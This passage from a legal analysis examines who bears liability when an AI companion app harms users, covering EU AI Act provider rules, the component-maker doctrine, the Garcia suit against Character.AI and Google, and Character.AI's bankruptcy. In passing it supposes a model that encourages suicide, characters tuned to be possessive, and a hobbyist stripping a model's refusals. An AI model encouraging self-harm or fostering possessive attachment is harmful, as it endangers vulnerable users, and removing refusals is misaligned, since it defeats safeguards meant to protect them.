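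The start-up counts as the provider of its app. Since August 2026 it has had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that exploit children's vulnerability in seriously harmful ways. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, takes over the provider's duties. These high-risk rules were also due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

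Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who retrains a model becomes a provider if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and then only for their own changes. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is nearly the same for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but the European threshold is about eleven times higher for one trained with 10²⁷. Neither threshold would make the hobbyist responsible, because removing refusals takes very little computing. A law meant to cover him would have to depend on what he changed, not on how much computing he used.

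### Makers of components

Product liability law has long divided responsibility between the maker of a part and the maker of the finished product. Andrew Ng's electric motor is a useful example. If a company puts a sound motor in a blender and leaves off the guard, the motor's maker is generally not liable. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of tort law, the motor's maker is liable if the motor itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the blender and this made the blender defective.

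This rule suits the companion app fairly well. A developer that sells the same access to everyone resembles the motor maker, although it would still be responsible for a model that encouraged suicide regardless of the app. If its engineers helped the start-up make the characters more possessive, it would share responsibility for the result. The altered weights resemble a motor that a stranger has rewired, so the victims would have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it.

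### Google and Character.AI

Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google was an early test of the component rule. Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the underlying model as Google engineers. In 2021 they wanted to release an earlier model, LaMDA, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start their own company. Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024 it agreed to license the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

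Judge Anne Conway let two claims against Google proceed, deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a case. On the component claim, she held that Character.AI's use of similar technology that Google had made public did not by itself make Google a parts supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design and provided specialised processors without which the app could not have existed. The judge considered this enough to suggest substantial participation, unlike in an earlier case, where a supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker.

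The second claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, and to show that knowledge Garcia relied on internal research in which Google staff had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. In 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected a claim that Twitter aided terrorists by offering them the same service as everyone else. Conway found Google's position different because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

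Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any of its components, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The case settled before a jury could decide the dispute.

The ruling is a limited guide for ordinary model suppliers because few have as close a relationship with a customer as Google had with Character AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes how Google developed the technology, lost it to a spin-out and then brought part of it back. The court's reasoning on cloud computing is also open to question. Processors are essential to any chatbot, but they did not make the characters seem human, which was the defect Garcia alleged. If supplying tailored computing were enough, a cloud company could become responsible for the design of every large customer's product.

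The distinction between public technology and a supplied part matters more for open weights. Published weights look much more like a part than a published method does, because they run inside the finished product, whereas a company that reads a method still has to build its own model. A developer could still argue that anything it publishes for everyone is exempt as public technology.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has since given families more reason to pursue suppliers. The company, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On 4 November, a court approved rules for bidding on its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If no suitable buyer appears, the company will close the platform. Bankruptcy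 generally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against other defendants, so a claim against a solvent supplier may be the only one worth much.

If a developer cannot pay, the AI LEAD Act can make a deployer pay in its place, but the Act has no equivalent rule for the reverse case. If a start-up built a companion app on a large developer's model and then went bankrupt, a school that had offered the app to pupils might owe everything the start-up owed, and could recover the money only by claiming against the bankrupt company. The large developer would still be liable only for its own faults, although it could have prevented more of the harm than the school and could better afford to pay.
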